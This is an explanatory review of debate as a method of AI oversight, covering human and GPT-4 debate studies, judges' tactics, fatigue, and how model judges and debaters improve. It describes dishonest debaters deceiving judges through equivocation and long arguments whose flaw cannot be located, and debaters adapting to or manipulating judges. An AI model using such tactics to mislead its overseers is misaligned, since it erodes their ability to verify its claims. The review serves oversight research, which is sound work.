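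In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they ran debates and, when the dishonest debater won, tried to work out why, changed the rules to prevent it, and started again. If the debates had begun to work reliably, they would have tried harder to break them, for example by offering a bounty. At first they planned to collect many verdicts and compare them statistically with baselines, as later studies did. They switched to a fixed target of more than 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading, partly because they could check it faster. The early debates fell short of what they wanted, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

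In free-flowing debates, dishonest debaters learned to evade questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or take control of the conversation by asking new ones. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. After each round, the debaters picked one disputed claim and argued only about that in the next, until they reached a claim small enough for the judge to decide.

These rules also made it more useful to switch between two meanings of a term. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could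 wait to see which step the opponent attacked, then choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater had to explain the switch in 250 characters to someone who already found displacement confusing.

The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim, before that copy knew which step would be attacked. Barnes told Filan that this is easy with a model, because researchers can save an earlier state of it, but that a person can't forget the rest of the debate. For people, Barnes and colleagues suggested rewinding the debate whenever an answer differed from what the questioner had expected, which depended on good faith. They also proposed teams of two, with one member waiting outside the room, but hadn't tried this.

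Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list the problems they had found by the end of 2020 and the rule that dealt with each. These are the ones that came from dishonest tactics:

| Dishonest tactic | Change in the rules |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Rounds that focus on one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | A separate question about which answer the claims support |
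| Switching between meanings of an ambiguous phrase | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same question again and again | Debaters pay part of their score to choose the next claim |
| Making a long argument in which nobody can find the mistake | None found |

An early sign of the last problem came when Barnes was playing both debaters herself. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

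Barnes and Christiano eventually worked out a method for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater finds a claim that would help the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true. The debater treats it as true and supports it with further claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these claims is false, but the debater doesn't know which, so cross-examination can't reveal it. Suppose the argument ends in 32 small claims and one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, must guess correctly five times in a row to find it, which has a probability of about 3%. The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying.

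These sessions show a kind of learning that an average over individual debaters can miss. Once one person has found a trick that works, others can copy it straight away, and a protocol that seemed reliable may stop working even if no one has become a better speaker. The sessions don't provide a learning curve, because the rules kept changing and verdicts from different months test different versions of the protocol. The debaters also included the people who designed it.

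It is hard to say whether a similar trick would have worked in New York. Long chains of reasoning are hard to fit into 750 characters, and an honest debater who has the whole story can check a claim about the plot more easily than a claim about fluid pressure. But the New York debaters were trying to win one debate at a time under fixed rules, and each defended a wrong answer only about eight times, so they had little opportunity to look for a general method.

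## How participants learn an opponent's habits

The New York debaters had little opportunity to look for a trick that would keep working. The judges had more, because 163 of their sessions from July 2023 onwards were with GPT-4, which argued in much the same way every time. A judge who found a request that GPT-4 handled badly could make it again in the next session. Opponent modelling of this kind requires repeated meetings, a recognisable pattern, and a tactic that exploits it. The tactic works only while the opponent keeps to the pattern, which a model with fixed weights is unusually likely to do.

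### Repeated games against a fixed opponent

Rock, paper, scissors is convenient for studying how people learn an opponent's habits because nobody can expect to win more than a third of rounds against an opponent who plays at random. A player who does much better over many rounds has probably found a pattern in the opponent's moves. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, analysed the games of 218 people who each played 300 rounds against one of seven computer opponents. Each opponent followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as choosing the move that beats its own previous move.

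People won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds when their opponent followed a rule that depended only on one player's previous move. They won about 40% when the rule depended on who had won the last round, and 34.1%, no better than chance, against the most complex rule. Anyone who knew the rule could have won about 90%.

The hard part seems to be thinking of the rule. Cross and colleagues also tested an agent built from a language model, which wrote down guesses about its opponent and checked them against later moves. It did poorly against most of the patterns that people struggled with. When the researchers described the opponent's rule to it, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents. If people are similar, a judge who spots a debater's habit can give colleagues most of the benefit by telling them about it.

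Human opponents can change their play when someone exploits a habit. In an example from *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), one player overuses rock, so the other plays more paper, and the first then switches to scissors. The second player now loses by acting on the old habit. A program with a fixed rule never makes that switch, and people take advantage of this. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, found that participants learned to exploit predictable computer opponents even when this meant dropping a move that had just won. They played almost at random against opponents that nobody could exploit.

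A fixed program can keep losing in the same way even if it is much stronger than the person playing it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in leading Go programs, and it discovered an attack that people could copy. The attacker sets up a small group of stones, lets the opponent surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, and also beat two other programs at settings that top professionals normally can't beat. Learning the attack didn't make the expert a better Go player than the programs in general, and a judge who learns to catch one model lying may likewise be no better at judging anyone else.

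### What judges learned about GPT-4

According to the feedback notes published by Michael and colleagues, judges learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, because its reply might give away the correct answer even when it had to argue against it. They took a lack of quotations, or quotations that had little to do with the claims around them, as a sign of dishonesty. Other advice was to treat the model like ChatGPT, for example by asking for bulleted lists or threatening to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations.

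According to the notes on human advisers, asking for evidence for the other answer might not work, and it didn't work in the consultancy about "The Cool War". In the GPT-4 debate on the same question, the judge asked both sides to summarise the story. The copy arguing for the wrong answer volunteered the evidence about the stolen car that the human adviser had left out. The other copy had already brought it up, though, and the judge stayed at 50%.

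In the GPT-4 consultancy, the judge told the model to pretend to be a debater for the other answer. The model offered one quotation, then explained why that reading was less convincing. Because the model was arguing for the correct answer, its reply pointed toward the truth. But the judge again stayed at 50%, and was convinced only after asking for more evidence. Neither tactic settled the question by itself in these hand-picked sessions.

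A student adviser who lost after giving a frank summary could be more careful next time. GPT-4's prompt contained nothing about the judges' tactics, so judges could reuse a successful question without the model getting better at avoiding it.

### Whether the tactics helped

If the tactics worked, judges should have been especially good at catching GPT-4 when it argued for the wrong answer. They did better in those consultancies than in the ones where GPT-4 argued for the correct answer. With human advisers, judges did better when the adviser argued for the correct answer. The figures marked "about" in this table again assume that advisers argued for each answer equally often.

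| Adviser | Judge accuracy, adviser argues for wrong answer | Judge accuracy, adviser argues for correct answer | How often judges sided with the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 74% | About 44% |
| Human | 60% | About 88% | About 64% |

Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie, or a good argument for the other side, gave judges a strong reason to vote against the model. When the model was honest, judges found no such reason but could never be sure they hadn't missed one. This fits the list of tactics, several of which can expose a dishonest model but none of which can confirm that a model is honest.

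The 13-point gap between the two GPT-4 figures could be due to chance, since with 76 sessions split about evenly, the standard error of the difference is roughly nine points. Chance is much less likely to explain why judges did much better against dishonest GPT-4 than against dishonest people. But GPT-4 was a poor liar, so judges might have done this without any special tactics.

Judges may also have distrusted GPT-4 in general. A judge who becomes more willing to vote against every adviser will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, without getting better at telling them apart. The advice about quotations could have had this effect. In consultancy, GPT-4 averaged 169 characters of new quotation per round, out of a permitted 500, while human advisers averaged 402. These averages combine honest and dishonest sessions. If GPT-4 also quoted little when it was honest, a judge who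 treated few quotations as a warning sign would have rejected some correct arguments.

Judges' skill also varied far more when the consultant was GPT-4 than when it was a person. In the team's statistical model, the variance in skill between judges was 2.8 with GPT-4 and 0.3 with human consultants. These estimates imply that, with GPT-4, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% of the time. With human consultants, the figures are about 60% and 86%.

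One explanation for this spread is that some judges had learned how to question GPT-4 and others hadn't. But the team shared its tactics at meetings, which should have made judges more alike unless some ignored the advice. Judges may also have differed in their prior use of chatbots or their patience with repetitive answers. The estimate is also imprecise, because 76 sessions come to about four per judge if all 19 participants judged. The study did not give the tactics to some judges and withhold them from others, so its data can't isolate the tactics' effect.

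If the tactics helped, the 80% average for consultancy with GPT-4 partly measures what these judges knew about this model. New judges might do worse with GPT-4, and the experienced judges might lose their advantage against a model that summarised stories more carefully.

### When the opponent changes

People can adapt when an opponent's behaviour changes, but usually only after losing. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, participants played 15 games against a human, one of two robots or a laptop. The opponents played straightforwardly for three games and then switched to a deceptive strategy. The researchers used one round of each game to measure adaptation. Nearly all participants lost that round in the fourth game, but more than half won it in later games, though they did worse against the human than against the machines.

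Developers can make a similar change by replacing a model with a new version, even a more accurate one. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to label objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay to have the correct label computed, in which case they earned nothing for that object. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

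Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. When this version made errors only where the old one had, the workers' results improved. When it made errors in new places, they did worse than workers who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn where the new version failed.

The payments show how costly outdated knowledge can be. Consider a worker who has learned all of the old version's errors and accepts its advice on the other 80% of objects. Suppose the new version gets all of the old problem cases right, but all its own errors, 15% of objects, fall among those the worker trusts. Until the worker notices, the average earnings per object change as follows:

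before the update: 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents

after the update: 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

A newcomer who accepted every suggestion from the new version would earn 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per object. The experienced worker would temporarily earn less than that.

Bansal and colleagues propose retraining models with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make. Users learn different things about the same system, so Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the retraining to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average, and by much more for some users. Both methods assume that the developer wants users' knowledge to remain valid, but a developer who trains a debater to win would have good reason to remove the habits that let judges catch it.

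Marvin made no arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether judges can recognise a model's style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, studied this by asking people whether a person or an AI had written short news and magazine articles. Five people who often used chatbots for writing recognised 92.7% of the articles by GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, and mistook 3.3% of the human-written ones for AI writing. Four people who didn't use chatbots for writing did about as well as chance. Nobody received feedback on their answers. The researchers didn't assign people to use chatbots, so the frequent users may also have been more attentive readers. However, their explanations often cited words and sentence patterns that AI models overuse.

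When OpenAI released o1 during this experiment, Russell and colleagues added articles written by o1-Pro. Four of the five frequent users still recognised at least 90% of them. The fifth recognised 16.7%, down from 93.3% on the previous set, which GPT-4o had written and paraphrased. This person had come to rely on contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Earlier, when the articles came from Anthropic's Claude instead of GPT-4o, another participant, who paid particular attention to vocabulary, had fallen from 96.7% to 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that set as AI-written.

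The researchers then collected the clues that the five used and told o1-Pro to avoid them. Four still recognised at least 86.7% of the articles, while the person misled by slang recognised none. A majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the experiment's 300 articles, because they relied on different clues. A group of judges may therefore cope with a new model even if one member's method stops working.

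Retraining doesn't always remove the weakness that a tactic exploits. KataGo, one of the Go programs that the expert had beaten, was retrained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained attacking programs then used new versions of the attack to win 65% of games against one retrained KataGo and 56% against a later one with far more search per move. Wins by specially trained programs don't show that a person could still win by repeating the old attack.

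### Hiding who is arguing

Judges can also become more accurate because they know a particular colleague, which gives researchers no evidence about debate itself. A judge who knows that one student becomes vague when defending a wrong answer may vote correctly without following the argument. The New York software therefore hid participants' names until everyone had completed the feedback form. It also released both debaters' speeches to the judge at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs.

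The form listed names for each role and asked participants whether they knew or could guess who else had been in the session. The answers can show whether hiding the names worked. Someone choosing at random among 18 colleagues would be right about 6% of the time, so a much higher rate would suggest that people were identifying one another. They might do so without recognising anyone's writing. Usually only two or three participants read each story in order to debate it, so a judge who knew which colleagues had read it would have few names to choose from.

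Writing style can easily reveal who a participant is. In both the human debate and the human consultancy about "The Cool War", the participant arguing for the wrong answer misspelled "colonel" as "colonol" and added the same remark about Russia funding the "cuban missle crisis". The two were almost certainly the same person. No judge would have seen both sessions, because nobody judged two questions on the same story, but a judge who met this debater on other stories could have learned to recognise the spelling.

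Hiding names also couldn't hide whether a debater was a person or GPT-4. Judges had separate tactics for GPT-4, which they could use only if they knew or could tell it was debating. Any general distrust of AI could therefore affect their verdicts, even if they knew nothing about how GPT-4 debated.

### Debaters adapt to the judge

The New York debaters also saw the judge's probabilities and comments after every round, so they could adapt to a judge without knowing who it was. In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge told debater A that A would win if the conversation debater B kept quoting was part of a plan to frame the Cubans. A made that argument in the next speech and won.

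In the consultancy on the same question, the judge repeatedly asked for evidence of Pashkov's intentions, and the dishonest adviser kept citing the line about favouring any disturbance close to the United States. Finally the judge asked only for confirmation that this was the real Pashkov, not the American colonel disguised as him. The adviser could tell from the judge's questions exactly which doubt remained, and supplied quotations about the disguises. The judge voted for the wrong answer.

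In their pilots, the researchers had tried debates without comments from the judge. Honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was, and judges kept basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. Letting debaters see the judge's reactions therefore helps the honest side as well, and Michael and colleagues included a question on the feedback form about how well each debater had responded to the judge's concerns. Khan and colleagues found that judges' comments made no difference to accuracy, but their debates were between models, so people who face the same judges for months may still learn to manipulate them. Reinforcement learning can take this adaptation much further when the judge is a model with fixed weights.

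The feedback notes advised both judges and debaters to hide their frustration. Judges could also hide what they believed. Michael and colleagues argue that their scoring rule gave judges no reason to misreport their probabilities between rounds, but only the final probability affected the score. A judge who was already fairly convinced could report 50% to make the debaters produce more evidence, losing only the small penalty for another round.

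## Fatigue and lapses of attention

Some judges in New York stopped too soon even with a penalty that small, and others overlooked an argument on the screen. Of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in debates between people, Michael and colleagues attribute about nine partly to a missed argument for the correct answer, six to stopping after one round, and two to stopping right after switching sides. These judges may have been tired, but people also overlook things when they are rested.

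### Tired, bored or just inattentive

Tiredness builds up during a sitting and fades with rest. Motivation can decline over weeks as the novelty wears off, and a short break won't restore it. Inattention can happen at any time, including in someone's first session. All three lead to the same mistakes, so researchers can't tell them apart without knowing when each mistake happened and how long the person had been working.

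| Cause | When mistakes become more common | Effect of a short break | What else could produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Late in a sitting | Fewer mistakes | Harder cases coming later in the day |
| Falling motivation | In later weeks | Little change | Harder questions, or less careful newcomers |
| Ordinary inattention | No particular time | Little change | Practice and boredom cancelling out |

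Michael and colleagues sorted the mistakes by type rather than by when they happened, so their figures show lapses but not fatigue. The workload gives little reason to expect exhaustion. A debate between people took about two person-hours, and a story took about half an hour to read. Even if all 413 sessions had taken two person-hours, the 19 participants would have averaged about 43 hours each over seven months. But some people did much more than others, and the team set aside fixed times each week, so there may have been a few long evenings.

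The judges recruited by Khan and colleagues worked longer hours. They spent more than a thousand hours on judging, or roughly 50 hours each over eleven weeks if the 21 who stayed did nearly all of it. They reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates, and inattention contributed to 25% of those mistakes. It therefore contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of all debates, compared with about 6% in New York. This comparison is rough, because the two teams labelled mistakes separately and Khan and colleagues had selected their judges partly for careful explanations. Still, it doesn't suggest that more hours meant more lapses.

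Both figures leave out lapses that did no harm, such as the overlooked word in the debate about "The Cool War". Similarly, the risk of stopping after one round can't be calculated without the number of one-round debates that ended in a correct verdict. Six mistakes would be an error rate of 30% if 20 debates stopped there, but 15% if 40 did, which is about the same as for all debates.

Asking several judges the same question can reduce the harm from lapses, since they are unlikely to overlook the same thing. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts per question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. That removed more mistakes than the researchers had attributed to inattention, so pooling must also have corrected other kinds of error. They leave open how much of the gain came from averaging out differences between judges,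 as opposed to differences in how well the debaters argued.

### The cost of another round

For a well-calibrated judge at 90% confidence, another round is worth the 0.05 penalty if it raises confidence to about 91.5%. But Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round, which the score didn't count, made judges stop too early.

Suppose a judge finds the effort of another round as unpleasant as losing *e* points of score. Continuing is then worthwhile only if

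expected gain in score > 0.05 + *e*

A judge at 90% has to expect to reach about 94% if *e* is 0.1, and about 96.5% if *e* is 0.2. Nobody measured *e*, and it probably varied with the judge's mood, the quality of the debate and how long the debaters took to reply. Judges were paid by the hour, so their wage gave them no reason to hurry. Raising the reward for a correct verdict, as the team proposed, would work only if judges cared enough about the reward to make the extra effort.

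Overconfidence could also make judges stop early, even if they didn't mind the effort of continuing. A judge who reports 95% expects to lose 0.29 points, so becoming completely certain seems to be worth only 0.29. But New York judges who were at least that sure were right only 88% of the time, and someone who reports 95% with that accuracy loses 0.58 points on average. Such a judge underestimates the possible benefit of finding out more by half. The final probabilities in the six one-round debates could help distinguish overconfidence from fatigue, since a judge who stops at 70% probably wants to be finished, while one who stops at 97% may sincerely think the matter is settled.

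Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly to prevent early stopping. Of the 16 judges who answered their survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. These answers suggest that judges don't necessarily mind reading another round when the task already includes it, although it is easier to favour longer debates in a survey than to read them.

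### Do people get worse during long work?

A tired judge may find each further question more of an effort, which would raise *e* and make stopping more tempting. The broader theory, called decision fatigue, is that making decisions is mentally tiring and makes later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from court judges. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* gives the usual figures, with the share of favourable rulings falling gradually from about 65% to nearly zero before a food break, then returning abruptly to about 65%.

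Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, summarise the dispute that followed. The original researchers thought that prisoners' parole cases came up in a more or less random order, and concluded that tired judges fell back on the safe option of refusing parole. Critics mainly argued that the effect was overestimated. An unpublished replication found a weaker one, and later studies of courts came out on both sides. Andersson and colleagues warn that in much of this research somebody schedules the cases in advance, perhaps for reasons connected with the outcome. If weak applications tended to come up just before lunch, judges would look harsher before lunch even if they never got tired. (Harsher rulings aren't necessarily less accurate ones, either.)

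To avoid this problem, Andersson and colleagues studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where which nurse got which call at any given moment was essentially random. When shifts overlapped, they compared nurses who had started in the morning with those who had started in the afternoon. They also compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods. They reasoned that tired nurses would gather less information and therefore choose their own most common urgency rating more often, or choose a higher one to be safe. A journal had accepted the plan for these tests in advance, which left little room to pick whichever analysis gave an interesting result.

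Andersson and colleagues found neither effect. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. This counts against the idea that decision fatigue is a general problem in skilled work, although they don't rule out weaker or more specific effects. They measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right.

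Accuracy is easier to check in cancer screening, because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that their accuracy would decline over time. In a classic experiment, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for jumps of two positions instead of one, and got worse at noticing them after half an hour.

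The mammogram experts showed no such decline. The share of cancers they caught didn't change over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. By the 200th case, they were calling back 3.2% of women for further tests, down from 4.7% at the start, and spending 55 seconds per case, down from 74. Two experts examined each woman's images, and in part of the study they worked through the cases in opposite orders. Both became faster and called back fewer women, so easier cases at the end can't explain the pattern.

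There are two reasons for caution in applying this to debate. First, the experts chose when to rest, so the result doesn't show what happens to people who have to continue when they want to stop. Second, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts may have become more reluctant to call women back, without getting better at recognising cancer. This can raise overall accuracy when fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. A debate judge can't become more accurate by favouring one answer in this way, because each answer is equally likely to be correct.

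Other studies do find a decline. In Norway, the number of cancers that radiologists detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%, but the earlier and later cases may have differed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that forecasts were less accurate when analysts issued many in one day. Those may have been days when a lot of companies reported results, which could also have left analysts less time for each forecast.

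### Hasty labels and careless newcomers

Annotation, in which people label texts one after another, resembles judging more closely than screening does. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs that annotators had stopped thinking about each text and were repeating the same label. On average, annotators gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly in the batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. But the study had only three annotators, and the trend was weak in one of them. Careful annotators would also have produced longer runs if the later batches contained more texts with the same sentiment.

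*What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, found that annotators who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. The pattern looked like fatigue, but these annotators were new to the study and hadn't had time to tire of it. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, so they recruited all annotators at once in later studies to avoid it.

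The New York team also hired different people in spring and summer. If lapses there became more common towards August, the newcomers might have been less attentive, or those hired earlier might have been losing interest. Following the same judges from month to month would separate these explanations, but judges averaged about eight debates between people, so most would have too few lapses to show a trend.

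### Model judges and longer transcripts

A model with fixed weights doesn't tire from one session to the next, but its accuracy can still depend on how much it reads. Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo for up to six rounds on 400 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same.

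These transcripts were limited to 900 words for three rounds, which would be about 1,800 for six, so the weaker judge had enough room for them in its context window. Khan and colleagues think it had trouble weighing the arguments as they accumulated. They also suggest that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive in later rounds. But during best-of-N selection, GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments for the wrong answer as less convincing in later rounds. Perhaps the additional arguments misled mainly the weaker judge.

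In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive, possibly because asking questions made the judge model less inclined to agree with them. Debate's measured advantage over consultancy with these judges therefore depends partly on the number of rounds. Both models are now several generations old, so a current model could begin to lose accuracy at a very different point, or not at all.

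Model judges also have lapses, but these don't depend on how long they have been working. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict when Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the two answers, in some cases with more than 98% confidence both times, so they had models judge every debate in both orders. Taking a majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo cut its errors by 19%, and further votes didn't help. Pooling removed well over half of the human judges' errors, but those verdicts came from different people, while the model verdicts all came from the same model.

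## What a model can pick up without retraining

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge also rose by about six percentage points when Khan and colleagues put two to four finished debates from the New York study in its prompt, each followed by the letter of the correct answer. Researchers have several other ways to change how a model with fixed weights performs later in a study, and each resembles a different part of human learning.

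| Route | What persists | For how long | Closest human change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current transcript | Everything said so far | Until the session ends | Adjusting to someone during a conversation |
| Worked examples | The same few sessions, shown every time | While researchers keep them in the prompt | Studying old debates before the first session |
| Written memory | Notes or past cases | From session to session | Learning from experience |
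| Best-of-N | Nothing in the model | One argument at a time | Writing many drafts and trying them on a friend |
| Revised prompt | The researchers' instructions | Until the next revision | Coaching |

### The transcript

In most systems where models debate, the transcript is the only memory. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of such systems, developers usually paste the earlier arguments into the prompt at each step, sometimes compressing them to fit. This makes experiments easier to reproduce. Only 2.7% of the surveyed systems carry information from one session to the next.

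A model may not answer an argument even when the argument is in its prompt. Without advice for each round, the models that Khan and colleagues tested as debaters often repeated themselves or added to their own case. The researchers got them to engage with their opponents by telling them to set out their case in the first round, criticise the opponent's in the second, and give a rebuttal in the third. In the New York experiment, GPT-4 often repeated its earlier quotations, even though its input included them and an instruction, given twice, not to use them again.

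Model judges were less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo commented on the debate between rounds than when the debaters continued without comments. Human judges did equally well either way.

### Worked examples

Khan and colleagues found that examples helped GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, but adding more of the same examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate. Even for the stronger judges, accuracy levelled off or fell beyond about four examples.

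It is unclear whether GPT-4-Turbo learned something about weighing arguments from the example debates or just understood better what the task required. The researchers also tried using only debates that human judges had got wrong, thinking these might teach more. Up to four such examples worked as well as randomly chosen ones, but with more than four, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy began to fall. People might learn more from their mistakes because they can work out what misled them, whereas the model saw only the transcript and the letter of the correct answer.

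Because the same examples precede every case, a plot of accuracy by session number would be flat, but higher than without the examples. It would show no practice effects, even though the judge had in a sense already learned from them.

For debaters, Khan and colleagues marked the winner and loser in each example and ran a small tournament between four versions of Claude 2.1. The model was slightly more persuasive with eight examples than with none, but less persuasive with 32 than with none. Picking the best of eight arguments worked far better than either number of examples. The examples may have helped so little because they left out the stories, so the model couldn't tell which quotations the winner had considered and rejected. In New York, GPT-4 did get the stories with its two examples. But three stories of average length took up about 19,000 of the 32,000 tokens (word fragments) that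 the model could read at once, so there wasn't room for many more. These models are years old, and current ones may start to do worse at a quite different number of examples.

Khan and colleagues also used the New York debates to fine-tune GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge, with 569 samples. The model had gained nothing from debates in its prompt, but when they trained it to give only the correct letter, its accuracy rose to about that of Claude 2.1 without examples. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning as well made it less accurate. The researchers suspect that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate effectively itself.

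The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a debater on 1,063 arguments by winning human debaters. To fit the model's limits, they had to cut the stories to the passages around the debaters' quotations. The fine-tuned model was more persuasive than the original but less persuasive than Claude 2.0, which had received no such training.

### Notes from earlier tasks

Worked examples don't change as a model completes more sessions, but a model that writes notes and rereads them later comes closer to learning from experience. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Becoming Experienced Judges* with GPT-4.1, which chose the better of two answers to a question about an image. The model kept a page of general advice on judging and used it to write criteria for each case. It then criticised its own verdict, and it revised the page after every four cases. Nobody told it which answers were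 correct, so it was much like a person practising without feedback.

In a version that used less compute, the model first judged every case twice, once with the answers in each order. It kept the verdict if both judgments agreed and used the procedure with notes only if they conflicted. The two benchmarks in the table are separate sets of image questions.

| Method | Accuracy, first benchmark | Accuracy, second benchmark | Correct in both orders, first | Correct in both orders, second | Relative cost |
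|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 80.8% | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 62.7% | 82.8% | 53.7% | 76.9% | 5 |
| New criteria for each case, unchanging advice | 66.1% | 81.5% | 52.9% | 74.2% | 2.5 |
| Advice revised throughout | 74.5% | 79.9% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
| Advice revised on conflicting cases only | 67.6% | 83.6% | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of memory most directly, because they differ mainly in whether the advice changed. Revising the advice raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the first benchmark and lowered it by 1.6 on the second. The version that takes less compute looks better, especially on the stricter measure, but some of that improvement would come from any second attempt. A judge that contradicted itself on a case has already failed the both-orders test there, so a second attempt can only improve its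 score. Jwa and colleagues found, however, that revised advice helped more than unchanging advice on the conflicting cases. They also had to average over three random orderings of the cases, because a judge that keeps notes, like a person, can perform differently depending on which cases it sees first.

Notes helped less in games. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three models play five rounds of a game, review them and write a short strategy for later rounds. The games included Twenty Questions and Who is Undercover, in which players give clues about a secret word and try to work out which of them has a different word. The strategies were only about 250 tokens long but worked better than putting the full record of the five rounds in the prompt.

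In Twenty Questions, scores rose by 4% to 6%. These were the win rates in Who is Undercover:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 15.6% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Own strategy, from the rules alone | 6.3% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Own strategy, after five rounds | 17.2% | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| Strategy written by people | 18.8% | 34.4% | 40.6% |

With 32 test cases, one more win raises the score by about three points, so the gains from experience are about one game per model and could easily be luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did twice as well with a strategy it had written before playing. When the researchers tried the same approach on competition mathematics, one model stayed level and two got worse. Eight people who did the task improved faster and more steadily than the models.

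Wang and colleagues ran all players in a game on the same model so that familiarity with another model's behaviour wouldn't count as learning. In debate, that familiarity is part of what one would like to measure. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a memory that could in principle provide it to groups of models that debate a question among themselves. After a debate, each model stores a case for every round. In later debates, it looks for cases with similar questions and cases where the discussion had reached a similar state, including how far the participants agreed. The feedback stored with a case can come from a second model or from running a program, so nobody needs to supply the right answers. With such a memory, GPT-4 in the New York experiment might have learned to avoid the frank summaries that gave it away.

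Searching a stored collection of other people's debates is more like using a library than gaining experience. In *R-Debater*, Li and Li (2025) gave a model 1,000 items of past debate material to search for evidence and earlier moves. On 32 debates that weren't in the collection, it scored higher than strong language models without this system, and 20 experienced debaters rated it well for consistency and use of evidence. But the system also planned its arguments in stages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the collection alone.

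### Choosing among sixteen drafts

Best-of-N sampling can make a debater much more persuasive even though it retains nothing from the process. In the test phase of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debater wrote 16 versions of each argument. A scoring model, which like the judge hadn't read the story, was shown each version next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right. The researchers kept the version that gave the scoring model the highest probability of choosing the debater's answer. In one of their printed examples, one draft gets over 99.9% and another about 95%. The rejected drafts are discarded, and the process starts again in the next round.

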